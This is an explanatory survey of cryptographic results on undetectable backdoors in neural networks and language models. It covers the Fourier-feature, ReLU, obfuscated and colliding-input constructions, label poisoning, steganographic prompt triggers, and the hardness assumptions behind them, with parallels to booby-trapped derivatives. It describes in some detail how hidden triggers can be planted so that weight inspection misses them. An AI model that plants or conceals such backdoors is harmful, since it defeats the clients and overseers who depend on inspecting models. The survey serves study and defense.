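The key changes only a small share of the input. For an input with d entries, Snoogle can choose any whole number c and alter about d^(1/c) of them. With a million entries and c = 3, the key changes about 100 entries, and the total length of the change is 20. Changing fewer entries weakens the protection, because the pancakes exist only in the entries the key changes. In this example, the lattice problem that protects the pancakes has about 100 dimensions instead of a million.

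### The version with ReLU units

A ReLU unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. In the simple network that Goldwasser and colleagues consider, the first-layer weights are again random, and training sets only a threshold. The answer is "approve" if the average output of the units exceeds that threshold.

Snoogle picks a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's entries, fewer than the square root of their number. It draws weights that vary slightly more along this direction than honestly drawn weights, with a variance of 1 + θ instead of 1. Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input then spreads the units' sums more widely. The units turn negative sums into zeros, so the wider spread raises their average output past the threshold. This can only turn a refusal into an approval, which is the change Snoogle's customers want.

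Sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, is the problem of finding such a direction. If θ is small enough, the problem is hard under the planted clique conjecture, the one from the earlier example of 25 people whom a planter introduces to one another. As before, the guarantee is white-box because a test that detects tampered networks would also detect the hidden direction. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof that the trigger works, and they do not try to optimize the construction.

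### Certifying robustness

The bank might instead ask for a guarantee that no small change to an application can flip the answer. Suppose someone invents a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Any input to a tampered classifier can be changed slightly to trigger the backdoor, so the classifier cannot correctly be certified as robust. But an efficient procedure that certifies the honest classifiers must also certify the tampered ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. Any efficient procedure will therefore either approve fragile classifiers or reject robust ones.

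The argument applies only to procedures that inspect a finished model and leave it unchanged, so it does not cover methods that control how the training is done or that alter the model's behavior, such as averaging its output over many slightly randomized copies of the input. It also requires a backdoor for a training method that is robust. The signature construction works with any training method, but a certifier that reads the weights might find the signature check. The two white-box constructions would hide the backdoor from such a certifier, but they work only with their own training methods, which are not robust.

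### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues add to the definition of a backdoor the requirement that the key give its holder an advantage over everyone else. Their measure, backdoor strength, compares the key holder's worst result with the best result an efficient outsider can achieve. A key is worth having only if its strength is greater than 1. They report that the lattice-based construction has a strength below 1, meaning an outsider can do better without the key than Snoogle can with it, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

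The formula for the network suggests why. Each cosine goes through a full cycle when the sum inside it changes by 1. A random change of length 1 to the input shifts each unit's sum by a random amount, typically about 1, which is enough to put the cosine anywhere in its cycle. After such a change, either answer should be about equally likely, so an outsider would probably flip the answer within a few tries. The key is longer, with a length of at least 2, and 20 in the example above. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the backdoor's changes were far smaller than those that natural adversarial examples need, which they put at around √d. But √d is roughly an upper limit on the distance from a typical input to the nearest one that gets a different answer, and in a particular network that distance may be much shorter.

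This objection doesn't refute the undetectability theorem. The theorem implies that if outsiders can easily flip the answers of tampered networks, they can do the same to honest ones, since otherwise the attack would tell the two apart. In that case, the bank's real problem is that it chose a fragile training method.

The key to the ReLU network is not very useful either. For an input of length 1, the average output of the units is about 0.40. With 1,000 units, nearly all such inputs score between 0.36 and 0.44, so a useful threshold has to lie in that range. Anyone can raise a score from 0.40 to 0.44 without the key by increasing every entry of the input by 10 percent, a change of length 0.1. With θ = 1, doing this with the key takes a change of length about 0.32, and its only advantage is that it alters far fewer entries.

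The objection largely doesn't apply to the signature construction. Nobody can trigger its backdoor without the signing key, although an outsider can still exploit any adversarial examples the original classifier had. So none of the three constructions gives Snoogle both a backdoor that the bank cannot find in the weights and an ability that outsiders clearly lack. Both white-box results also cover only networks with one hidden layer and a first layer that stays random, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer. Later proofs address deeper networks and language models.

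### Poisoned labels are not enough

Snoogle controls the whole training process. According to Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an attacker who could only slip mislabeled examples into the bank's data would be in a weaker position. Any training procedure that installs a secret trigger rule from labeled examples is also an efficient way to learn that rule, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the training fails to install it.

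Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when recovering it amounted to a hard lattice-type problem. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of triggered inputs, which a bank that suspects nothing will not have. It also concerns recovering the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. Still, it explains why the 2022 constructions have to work through the random numbers or the weights.

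### Harm with and without a key

In the earlier example, a booby trap in a portfolio of derivatives cost the buyers $28,000. The seller did nothing more after the sale, and whoever held the trapped derivatives when the loans defaulted would have taken the loss. With a backdoored classifier, the bank loses nothing until someone uses the key. It could run the classifier for years and get the same accuracy as with an honestly trained one.

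The buyer of derivatives cannot calculate the portfolio's expected payoff, so the seller can lower it without the buyer noticing. The bank, however, can measure its classifier's accuracy, so an undetectable backdoor has to leave the accuracy unchanged and can do harm only through inputs that someone has chosen on purpose.

The danger of a backdoor therefore depends on who can feed the model altered inputs. In *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), an article from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, co-author Or Zamir calls it "inherently dangerous" to let somebody else train a network and then use it as received. That warning is fair for a bank whose applicants fill in their own forms, but too strong for a model that receives only measurements from its owner's instruments, because a key holder would first need a way to tamper with those.

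## Later proofs for deep networks and language models

Two results since 2022 show how to hide backdoors in deeper networks, even from a client who reads every weight. The 2024 method scrambles the model so thoroughly that the client learns almost nothing from reading the weights. The July 2026 method leaves the weights readable but adds almost nothing to the network that an honestly trained one wouldn't also have.

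### Scrambling the whole model

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and colleagues consider a trainer who trains each network by any method, converts it into a circuit of simple logic gates, scrambles the circuit and converts the result back into a network before delivering it. The client can run this network but cannot work out how it reaches its answers. Trainers might do this honestly to protect trade secrets, much as Microsoft sells Office as machine code and keeps the source code secret. Kalavasis and colleagues call the process the "honest obfuscated pipeline", and the scrambled models it produces form their honest distribution.

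Their scrambling tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which turns a program into another that gives the same output on every input. If two programs have the same size and always give the same output, no efficient tester can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. For example, one program might compute (a + b)² and another a² + 2ab + b². If they are padded to equal size, someone who receives a scrambled copy of one cannot tell which formula is inside.

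A backdoored program sometimes gives a different output from the honest one, so the guarantee does not apply to that pair directly. The proof needs a third program. It also uses an algorithm like the one in the earlier example, which stretches 100 random bits to 200:

- The honest program runs the trained network.
- The decoy runs the same network, but it also stretches 100 bits of each input and gives the trainer's chosen answer if the result equals a stored number. The stored number is 200 truly random bits.
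- The backdoored program is identical to the decoy, except that the trainer made the stored number by stretching 100 secret bits.

The chance that even one input can set off the decoy is below one in 10³⁰, because stretching produces so few of the possible numbers. If none can, the decoy behaves exactly like the honest program, and scrambling makes the two indistinguishable to any efficient tester. An efficient tester also cannot tell the decoy from the backdoored program, because that would require telling stretched bits from random ones. So no efficient tester can tell a scrambled honest program from a scrambled backdoored one.

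A simpler plan would be to store a solvable logic puzzle in the backdoored program and an unsolvable one in the honest program. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that this fails because the conjecture that such puzzles are hard applies only to the worst cases.

The theorem covers any training method, as long as the trainer obfuscates the model afterwards. It assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. The last digits of the input's numbers contain the trigger and a digital signature that stops customers from copying the trigger.

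### Triggers in text

A prompt to a language model has no last digits to alter, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the trainer has a steganographic function, which can hide a string of bits in a prompt and later recover it. They give the example of a dictionary that pairs each word with a common typo, where the correct spelling stands for 0 and the typo for 1. The delivered program contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. The program checks each prompt for the secret bits and answers with the malicious model if it finds them.

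The definition of a steganographic function requires only that the bits be recoverable, not that the altered prompt read naturally or keep its meaning, so the theorem does not guarantee an inconspicuous trigger. With the typo scheme, hiding 100 random bits would put about 50 typos into one prompt. This version also has no signature, so anyone who recovers the secret bits from one prompt can use them in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave it to future work to build a version that resists this copying.

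### Why scrambled models remain theoretical

Cryptographers have known since 2021 how to construct indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but nobody can run the construction on anything like a modern network. A network with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for each word it produces, and each multiplication takes a thousand or more logic gates, so the circuit would have about a trillion gates before the obfuscator made it larger. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical.

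Even with better obfuscators, the honest models would have to be scrambled too. The theorem compares one scrambled model with another, so it gives no guarantee about a backdoor in a network that the client receives in ordinary form. In the language-model version, the honest program would also need padding as large as a second language model, because the guarantee covers only programs of equal size. A client who accepts a scrambled model has given up most of the benefit of seeing the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues describe obfuscation as reducing white-box access to something close to black-box access. In practice, their result is nearer to the 2022 signature theorem than the label "white-box undetectable" suggests.

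### Inputs that collide

Bogdanov and colleagues need no scrambling. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a frozen grid of bell-curve numbers. It compresses an input with n entries into m weighted sums, where m is much smaller than n.
- The later layers neither magnify small differences nor wipe out large ones. The distance between two outputs has to stay between two fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding sets of sums.
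- Inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Engineers have used random compression for decades because it roughly preserves the distances between data points. The condition on later layers is the most restrictive. It excludes ordinary ReLU units, because they replace negative sums with zero, but allows "leaky" ones, which multiply negative sums by a small number such as 0.01. It also excludes any later layer with fewer units than the one before it, so a classifier that ends in a single yes or no, like the bank's, does not qualify. The networks that qualify produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar inputs close together.

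Two different inputs collide if the network gives them almost the same output. Here the key holder can change the input a great deal while barely changing the output, whereas the 2022 backdoors let him change an answer by barely changing the input. A system that compares embeddings to check whether someone has altered a photograph would miss this change. However, he can add only one secret pattern or a multiple of it, and the pattern looks like static, so he could not use it to swap one face for another.

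The key is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. In a network with n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 first-layer units, n/m is 100, and adding a typical list of this kind to an input changes each first-layer sum by about 100. The dishonest trainer chooses his key first, then draws bell-curve weights that almost exactly cancel it, so adding the key changes each sum by only about 10⁻²⁸. He trains the other layers exactly as an honest trainer would.

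### Why unlimited computing does not help

An honest grid should already contain about 10²⁰ patterns that cancel this well, because there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns and each has a chance of about 10⁻²⁹⁹⁰ of cancelling in all 100 sums. But they are extremely hard to find. The best efficient method known finds patterns that change each sum by about 10. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that no efficient method can find patterns that change each sum by much less than 1 if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard.

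Tampering changes only which grids are likely. The dishonest trainer is twice as likely to produce a grid with twice as many cancelling patterns, because twice as many choices of key lead to it. If every grid had the same number of patterns, tampered and honest grids would have identical distributions. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from grid to grid, so the two distributions are statistically close. This part of the proof is no harder for deep networks, because both trainers compute the later layers from the grid in the same way, and applying the same computation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart.

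A buyer with unlimited computing power who found a booby trap in a portfolio of derivatives would have near-proof of fraud. If he searched the network's first layer, he would find the trainer's key among some 10²⁰ others, but an honest network would contain about as many. Unlike the dishonest seller, who altered the product, the dishonest trainer has mainly gained knowledge about the network, and no inspection of the finished network can reliably reveal that knowledge.

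An outsider with unlimited computing power could find their own key and gain the same control as the trainer, even over an honestly trained network.

### How large the margin is

The theorem gives a statistical distance of about √(m/n) between honest and tampered networks, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is 0.1 when n/m = 100, and the inequalities in the proof give about 0.13 for 10,000 inputs and 100 units. No tester's advantage on a single network can exceed this distance.

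Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that detects tampering slightly better than chance. The tester adds up the squares of the grid's million weights. For an honest grid, the total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. For a tampered grid, it averages about 999,900, because the cancelled pattern removes about 1 from the total for each unit. A tester who guesses "tampered" whenever the total is below 999,950 has an advantage of about 0.03 and is right 51.4 percent of the time.

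That advantage is useless against a single network, but it grows when many networks are tested together. A regulator who collected 1,000 such networks from one trainer, each with its own random draw, could combine the totals and tell an honest trainer from a dishonest one about 87 percent of the time. The 2022 guarantees do not weaken in this way, because they leave any efficient tester with only a negligible advantage. The 2026 theorem holds against much more powerful testers, but with a much larger margin. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about a million inputs for every first-layer unit.

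The same ratio determines the backdoor strength, which is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

where the distortion measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is about 10²⁷ before allowing for distortion. With leaky ReLU units that multiply negative sums by 0.01, every layer can divide it by 100. The guaranteed strength falls below 1 at about 14 layers. An outsider might still be unable to match the key holder in a deeper network, but the theorem would no longer prove it.

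The figure of 10²⁷ also assumes unlimited precision. Standard 32-bit weights are accurate to only about seven digits, so rounding alone would change each sum by far more than 10⁻²⁸. Rounding makes the key much weaker than the formula implies, but it does not make the tampering easier to detect.

### The clothing demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network of this kind for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of clothing in ten categories. The frozen first layer compresses each image's 784 pixels into 256 sums. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings identified the type of clothing about 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. To leave room for the secret pattern, they then made all the images grayer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 percent. When they added an enlarged copy of the pattern to a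 picture of an ankle boot, the embedding of the altered picture was much closer to that of the original than to that of another ankle boot chosen at random.

This shows that the key works and that the three conditions allow a moderately useful network. It does not test the theorem, because n/m is only about 3. At that ratio the formula for the margin gives 0.57, and the formula for the strength gives less than 1 even without distortion. Bogdanov and colleagues do not estimate how far the tampered network is from an honest one. They report that they can bring the colliding embeddings orders of magnitude closer together than those of other images in the same category, depending on how well they want to hide the tampering. But in an honest grid of this shape, even the best pattern changes the sums by roughly 15 percent of the usual amount. A key that did a thousand times better would almost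 never occur by chance, so a tester with unlimited computing power could treat it as proof of tampering.

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted very strong keys in single layers with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 units. The planted pattern changed the output by about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern that three search methods found changed it several hundred million times as much. A fourth method, which looks for short vectors in lattices, also failed on smaller examples unless the planted pattern cancelled too exactly. The statistical theorem does not cover keys this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient testers would still miss them, but they have not proved it.

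### The key as proof of origin

A trainer can also use the key honestly, to prove that a network is his. He publishes the pattern, and anyone can run the network once on an input of all zeros and once on the pattern. Nearly identical outputs show that he knew a pattern that nobody else could feasibly find. But publishing the pattern lets others use it to control the network. He could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that he knows the pattern without revealing it and can be repeated as often as he likes.

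Strictly, this identifies whoever drew the first layer. If someone else kept that layer and retrained all the others, the original trainer's proof would still work, but it would stop working if they disturbed the first layer. In the example above, adding random noise of about 1 percent to each first-layer weight would make the pattern change each sum by about 1 instead of 10⁻²⁸. A thief could erase the proof of ownership this way, and a cautious client could remove most of a backdoor's power without knowing whether there was one. A trainer caught with a key could also claim that he kept it to prove ownership, which makes dishonesty harder to establish.

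### The need for a known honest distribution

These white-box proofs all depend on an exact description of what an honest trainer would produce. In the 2022 and 2026 constructions, the honest trainer produces a layer of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and in the obfuscated pipeline, the output of the obfuscator. Each proof then works by replacing the honest source with a tampered one and showing that testers cannot notice the change.

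Nobody can describe the weights of an ordinary pre-trained model in this way. Training makes many small adjustments to fit a particular set of examples, and no formula gives the probability of ending up with a particular set of weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Marte Eggen and colleagues plant backdoors in modern classifiers but call their claim of undetectability conjectural. They expect a full proof to need a mathematical description of trained weights, which remains an open problem. Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, who also work on pre-trained classifiers, point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that the 2022 proofs had a natural baseline because the weights came from a known random source.

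A trainer might try to get around this by starting from a tampered random layer and then training every layer. The tampering would stay hidden, since the honest and tampered networks would go through the same training. But the key would probably stop working, because it depends on an almost exact cancellation that even small changes to the first layer would spoil. The proofs therefore keep that layer frozen.

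Two kinds of result avoid the problem by proving a different property. The 2022 signature construction proves only black-box undetectability. Kaneko discusses a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who write cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that even someone who reads all the weights cannot feasibly produce an input that triggers the backdoor. That claim needs no honest distribution, because it does not compare the model with an honest one. A client might notice something strange in the weights and still be unable to find out which inputs trigger it.

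## How strong the evidence is that detection is infeasible

Almost every guarantee of undetectability for derivatives and models holds only if some computational problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Such a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find planted groups, short lattice vectors and signing keys. The July 2026 result on colliding inputs is a partial exception, because it needs an assumption only for its claim that outsiders can't find a key of their own.

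The assumptions differ a lot in how much support they have. This is a rough ranking, best supported first:

| Assumption | What rests on it | Main support | Effect of quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Signature backdoors | Nearly all cryptography needs them | Would break some candidates, such as factoring |
| Short-vector problems in lattices are hard | Fourier-feature backdoors | Random instances are as hard as the worst case | No efficient attack known |
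| Planted clique is hard | ReLU backdoors, through sparse PCA | Decades of failed attempts, and proofs that several families of algorithms fail | Only modest speedups known, for related problems |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Backdoors in scrambled models | Constructions from older assumptions | Would break one of the main constructions |
| Planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect | Booby traps in derivatives | The known tests fail | No attack known |

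The existence of one-way functions is the weakest of these hardness assumptions, because if they did not exist, the lattice, clique and dense-subgraph assumptions would all be false. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* that almost any problem that is hard on typical instances, including planted clique and sparse PCA, yields one-way functions.

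Unlike the other assumptions, obfuscation would be easy if P equalled NP, because a computer could replace any program with the first equivalent one in alphabetical order. The theorem about scrambled models therefore assumes one-way functions separately. Slides by Ünal (2023), *Worst-Case Subexponential Attacks on PRGs of Constant Degree or Constant Locality*, list two ways to build obfuscation. One combines noisy linear equations, pairings (a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography) and generators of random-looking bits in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The other combines a lattice problem with a less familiar assumption about encryption. Both need an attacker's advantage to shrink much faster than the usual definition of "negligible" requires. Ranking obfuscation above the dense-subgraph assumption is a judgment call, based on cryptographers having attacked most of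 obfuscation's ingredients for many years, whereas few people have attacked the dense-subgraph problem at the settings a dishonest bank needs.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P ≠ NP concerns only worst cases, but undetectable cheating requires typical instances to be hard. Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by translating instances of a known hard problem into it. Jones, Potechin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* that such translations tend to distort the distribution and produce artificial instances. This makes them poorly suited to the bank's graph, which has to look random.

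A buyer only needs to tell whether some group in the graph is far denser than chance would allow, not find the densest group. Finding the densest group of a given size exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But Jones and colleagues know of no proof that it is NP-hard even to get within a constant factor of the best answer. The strongest hardness results for approximation rely on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. So even if P ≠ NP, the buyer's task could be easy on every graph, random or not.

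The evidence is strongest for lattice problems, because proofs show that an efficient method for solving random instances would also solve the worst instances of a related lattice problem. But that worst-case problem only requires finding a fairly short vector, and most researchers doubt that this version is NP-hard.

### How hard a planted clique is to find

In the earlier example of 25 people planted among 1,000, the planter adds about 150 pairs of acquaintances to a total that varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 350. A tester who only counts these pairs has an advantage of about 0.17 and names the right source 58 percent of the time. With a million people and a planted group of 250, the same test has an advantage of only about 0.02.

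*Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) describes stronger methods. Picking the people with the most acquaintances finds the group if its size is a large enough multiple of √(n log n), where n is now the number of people. Spectral methods, which look for the dominant patterns in the table of who knows whom, lower this to a multiple of √n. Message passing, which repeatedly updates the guess about each person using the guesses about the others, works down to about 0.61√n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still reports no efficient method for groups that grow more slowly than √n.

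A planted clique can still be found with enough computation. Among a million people, chance almost never produces 40 who all know one another, so someone searching for a planted group of 500 can stop after finding any 40 of its members. There are about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 to try, compared with about 10¹⁸⁶⁶ sets of 500. In general, the search takes about n^(log n) steps for n people. This is more than polynomial, because the exponent grows with n, but far less than the exponential time that the best attacks on a good cipher need. To be equally hard to detect, tampering that relies on planted cliques therefore needs a much larger object than tampering that relies on ciphers.

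Counting acquaintances also rules out strict undetectability, which requires a tester's advantage to be negligible. The advantage from counting is roughly the square of the group's size divided by n, which shrinks only polynomially. Ghosal and colleagues therefore assume only that no efficient tester has an advantage above 1/3. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025) proves that if planted clique is hard, no efficient tester can beat the best low-degree test, meaning one that adds up counts of small patterns, such as pairs or triangles of acquaintances.

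Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu showed in 2024 that detecting a clique and finding it are equally hard, because an efficient detector would also give an efficient way to find the clique. The conjecture therefore doesn't depend on which of the two the tester has to do.

### From planted clique to sparse PCA

The evidence that the ReLU backdoor is undetectable rests on the presumed hardness of planted clique, through a reduction in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013). The reduction splits the crowd into two halves and makes a table with a row for each person in one half and a column for each person in the other. Each entry is +1 if the two people know each other and −1 if they don't. For each row, the reduction then randomly flips all the signs or leaves them alone. If there is no planted group, every entry is a fair coin flip. If there is one, the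 columns for its members tend to agree in the rows for its members. The table then varies slightly more along a direction that involves only a few columns, which is the pattern that sparse PCA looks for. An efficient test for such directions would therefore detect planted cliques.

The network's weights are drawn from a normal distribution rather than by coin flips, so later researchers had to adapt the reduction to that case. The reduction also works in only one direction. A fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the main evidence that the ReLU backdoor is undetectable, but it would not necessarily detect the backdoor.

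Testers can also gain a small advantage in detecting this backdoor by adding up the squares of all the weights, as they can with the networks built for colliding inputs. For a network with 10,000 inputs, 1,000 units and twice the normal variance along the secret direction, this test would be right 54.5 percent of the time, or about 87 percent of the time with 100 networks from the same trainer. Of the 2022 constructions, only those based on signatures and lattices leave testers with a negligible advantage.

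### Tests for a booby trap

Arora and colleagues survey the methods a buyer of derivatives could use to detect tampering. Suppose a bank sells 100,000 derivatives of 10,000 loans each, drawn from a million classes, of which 20,000 are lemons. The derivatives contain a billion loans in total, far more than there are mortgages in the United States. The bank secretly puts 600 extra lemons in each of 1,000 derivatives.

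The simplest test looks for pairs of derivatives that share many classes. Two untampered derivatives share 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and two tampered ones share about 118. But among the five billion pairs, nearly 200 million untampered ones share at least 118, so no single pair reveals the tampering.

The buyer can combine these small excesses by counting four-cycles, each made up of two derivatives that both hold loans from the same two classes. A slightly more sensitive test takes the number of classes each pair of derivatives shares, subtracts the expected 100, squares the difference and adds up the squares. The trap raises this sum by about 16 standard deviations, so the buyer catches it. If the bank traps only 200 derivatives, the sum rises by less than one standard deviation, because the increase depends on the number of trapped pairs.

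A third test uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that runs in polynomial time, to compute an upper limit on how many lines any group of a given size can contain. For a group the size of the trap, with m derivatives and about n lemon classes, the limit in an honest portfolio is about √(Dmn), where D is the number of loans in each derivative. The trap contains md lines, where d is the number of extra lemons in each trapped derivative, so the test catches it if md is clearly larger than the limit. When d is close to √D, that happens only if trapped derivatives far outnumber lemon classes.

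The fourth test is an algorithm that Aditya Bhaskara and co-authors published in 2010. It counts small tree-shaped patterns, and it works when the hidden group has a higher log-density than the whole graph. Log-density is the logarithm of the average number of lines per dot divided by the logarithm of the number of dots. For example, a graph with 100 million dots and an average of 10,000 lines per dot has a log-density of 1/2. A hidden group of 10,000 dots has the same log-density if each member is joined to about 100 others in the group. Chance alone would give each member about one such line, so the algorithm can miss a group that is almost a hundred times denser than chance.

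Arora and colleagues required traps to evade this algorithm, although nobody had yet extended it to graphs with two kinds of dots. When d is close to √D, this requirement is the same as the earlier condition that more than √M of the M derivatives be trapped and more than √N of the N classes be lemons.

In the example, the bank cannot satisfy all these conditions. With 600 extra lemons per trapped pool, the log-density condition, read literally, requires at least about 3,000 trapped derivatives, but the four-cycle test starts to detect the trap at about 250. The bank can satisfy all the conditions only with larger portfolios. Suppose there are N^0.8 derivatives with N^0.6 loans each, and N^0.65 lemon classes. For large enough N, a trap of more than N^0.4 and fewer than N^0.55 derivatives escapes all four tests.

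Arora and colleagues then assume that every other efficient test fails in this region too, which they call the "(almost) strongest possible form" of the assumption that fits current knowledge. They note that a better algorithm would weaken their results gradually. For binary CDOs, the buyers' loss is proportional to the number of trapped derivatives, so a test that forced the bank to trap a tenth as many derivatives would cut the loss to a tenth.

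Buyers know more after the loans have defaulted or paid. In the basic model, every loan in a lemon class defaults. All the loans in a good class of 100 would default only about once in 10³⁰ cases, so the lemon classes become obvious, which exposes the trap. The bank can avoid this by using lemon classes in which only some of the loans default. If good classes default at rates between 20 and 80 percent and lemon classes at rates between 50 and 80 percent, half of the good classes look like lemons. For a somewhat different kind of random graph, Arora and colleagues prove that if the trap is hard to find before the loans default or pay, it stays hard to find afterwards. In that kind of graph, buyers can count lines to tell easily that the bank has tampered, but they can't tell which derivatives it trapped.

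Few people have publicly tried to break the assumption, whereas researchers have published factoring records for decades. In October 2009, the blog post *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, on Healthy Algorithms, offered code that generates honest and trapped graphs and invited readers to tell them apart. It warned that a clever algorithm could disprove the assumption "tomorrow". The post drew four comments, one of which suggested a line of attack.

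### What the lower bounds cover

Researchers can't prove that all efficient algorithms fail, but they can prove that large families of them do. For planted clique, these families include random local search, low-degree tests, statistical-query algorithms (which use only averages over the data), and the sum-of-squares method.

Sum-of-squares is a series of semidefinite programs that get more powerful, and slower, at each level. It includes the Bhaskara algorithm and the spectral methods as special cases. Jones and colleagues proved that where log-density predicts failure, sum-of-squares fails to detect planted dense subgraphs even at levels that take far more than polynomial time. For a random graph, they construct a set of averages that satisfies all the program's constraints as if the graph contained a dense subgraph, so the program cannot rule one out.

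The theorem is good evidence that dense subgraphs in general are hard to detect, but not that the bank's traps are. It covers ordinary graphs with hidden groups no larger than the square root of the number of dots. The bank's traps are hidden in graphs with two kinds of dots and have to be larger than the square root on both sides. Jones and colleagues cite the financial result as an application of the conjectured hardness, but the cases the theorem covers barely overlap with those the traps require.

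Evidence from cryptography has a similar limit. The financial assumption adapts one that Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proposed in 2010 for encryption, with smaller planted groups. In *Public-Key Encryption, Local Pseudorandom Generators, and the Low-Degree Method* (2023), Bogdanov, Kothari and Rosen showed that low-degree tests fail on planted structures of that type. They describe the low-degree method as "neither complete or sound" in general, because it misses algebraic attacks. For example, a test that looks at fewer than all the bits of a random string gives no information about whether the number of 1s is odd or even, although counting them is easy.

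No one has derived the dense-subgraph assumption from planted clique either. Ghosal and colleagues say they don't know how to do it even for the encryption version. Applebaum and his co-authors linked a weaker variant to cliques hidden in much sparser graphs than the usual ones. In ordinary graphs, researchers have got further by starting from a stronger assumption. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, assume that planted clique stays hard when the tester gets a hint about where the clique is. In one version, the tester knows a division of the vertices into groups that each contain exactly one clique vertex. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) reports that small hints give low-degree and statistical-query algorithms no important advantage.

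Small changes to a hard problem can make it easy, though. Ghosal and colleagues mention a 2016 encryption scheme inspired by cliques planted in a modified random graph. Other cryptographers later found a way to recover its secret key in polynomial time.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would factor integers quickly and so break signatures that rely on factoring, but a trainer could switch to lattice-based signatures. It would also break pairings, so obfuscation would have to rely on its lattice-based construction. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that would have solved some lattice problems efficiently, but within days readers found an error that he could not fix.

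Arora and colleagues wrote in 2012 that quantum computers did not seem to matter for the dense-subgraph problem. Havlicek and colleagues treat the hardness of planted clique for quantum computers as a separate assumption, because it does not follow from the ordinary conjecture and the lower bounds for restricted algorithms don't automatically apply to quantum ones. The best quantum algorithms for related problems take about the fourth root of the time needed by the classical methods they speed up. The same speedup on the million-person example would cut the search from 10¹⁹² sets to 10⁴⁸ steps, which is still infeasible.

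Havlicek and colleagues also prove that a quantum computer could detect the clique in about n² steps if someone supplied a special quantum state that combines all the graphs the source might produce. This result doesn't help a tester who has one ordinary graph.

### Infeasible at a fixed size

None of these conjectures settles whether tampering can be detected in an object of a given size, and this matters for the Fourier-feature backdoor. In the earlier example, Snoogle's key changes about 100 of a million inputs, so the lattice problem that protects the backdoor has only about 100 dimensions. In 2021 Léo Ducas and colleagues found a very short vector in a 180-dimensional lattice in under two months on a single machine, so the bank could probably find the pattern. The lattice-based encryption that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024 uses at least 512 dimensions. To reach that number,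 Snoogle would have to use the construction's next option, which changes about 1,000 inputs.

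## Proofs of protection that do not require finding the tampering

A buyer who cannot find tampering may still be able to prevent it or make it harmless. To tamper, a dishonest seller of derivatives has to control which loans go into which pool, and a dishonest model trainer has to control the random numbers, the weights or the inputs. Several proofs show how a buyer can take away that control, or undo its effects, without learning whether anyone cheated.

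### Taking the pooling away from the seller

Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could supply the random numbers that assign loans to derivatives. The seller would publish a numbered list of his loan classes, the authority would then publish its numbers, and anyone could recompute the pools and compare them with those on sale. Even if the seller could renumber his classes after the draw, he could overload only a handful of the 2,500 derivatives in the earlier example, because a random graph almost never allows more.

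Without such an authority, the seller might feed the current time into a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into random-looking digits. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, objects that the seller could try many different times and keep the most profitable result. In the example this would hardly help the seller, since a million attempts would add less than one expected failure to the usual 12, while a trap causes about 166. Still, no proof would cover the particular pools on sale. Using the digits of π instead would remove the seller's choice of time, but nobody has shown that they produce pools without a trap.

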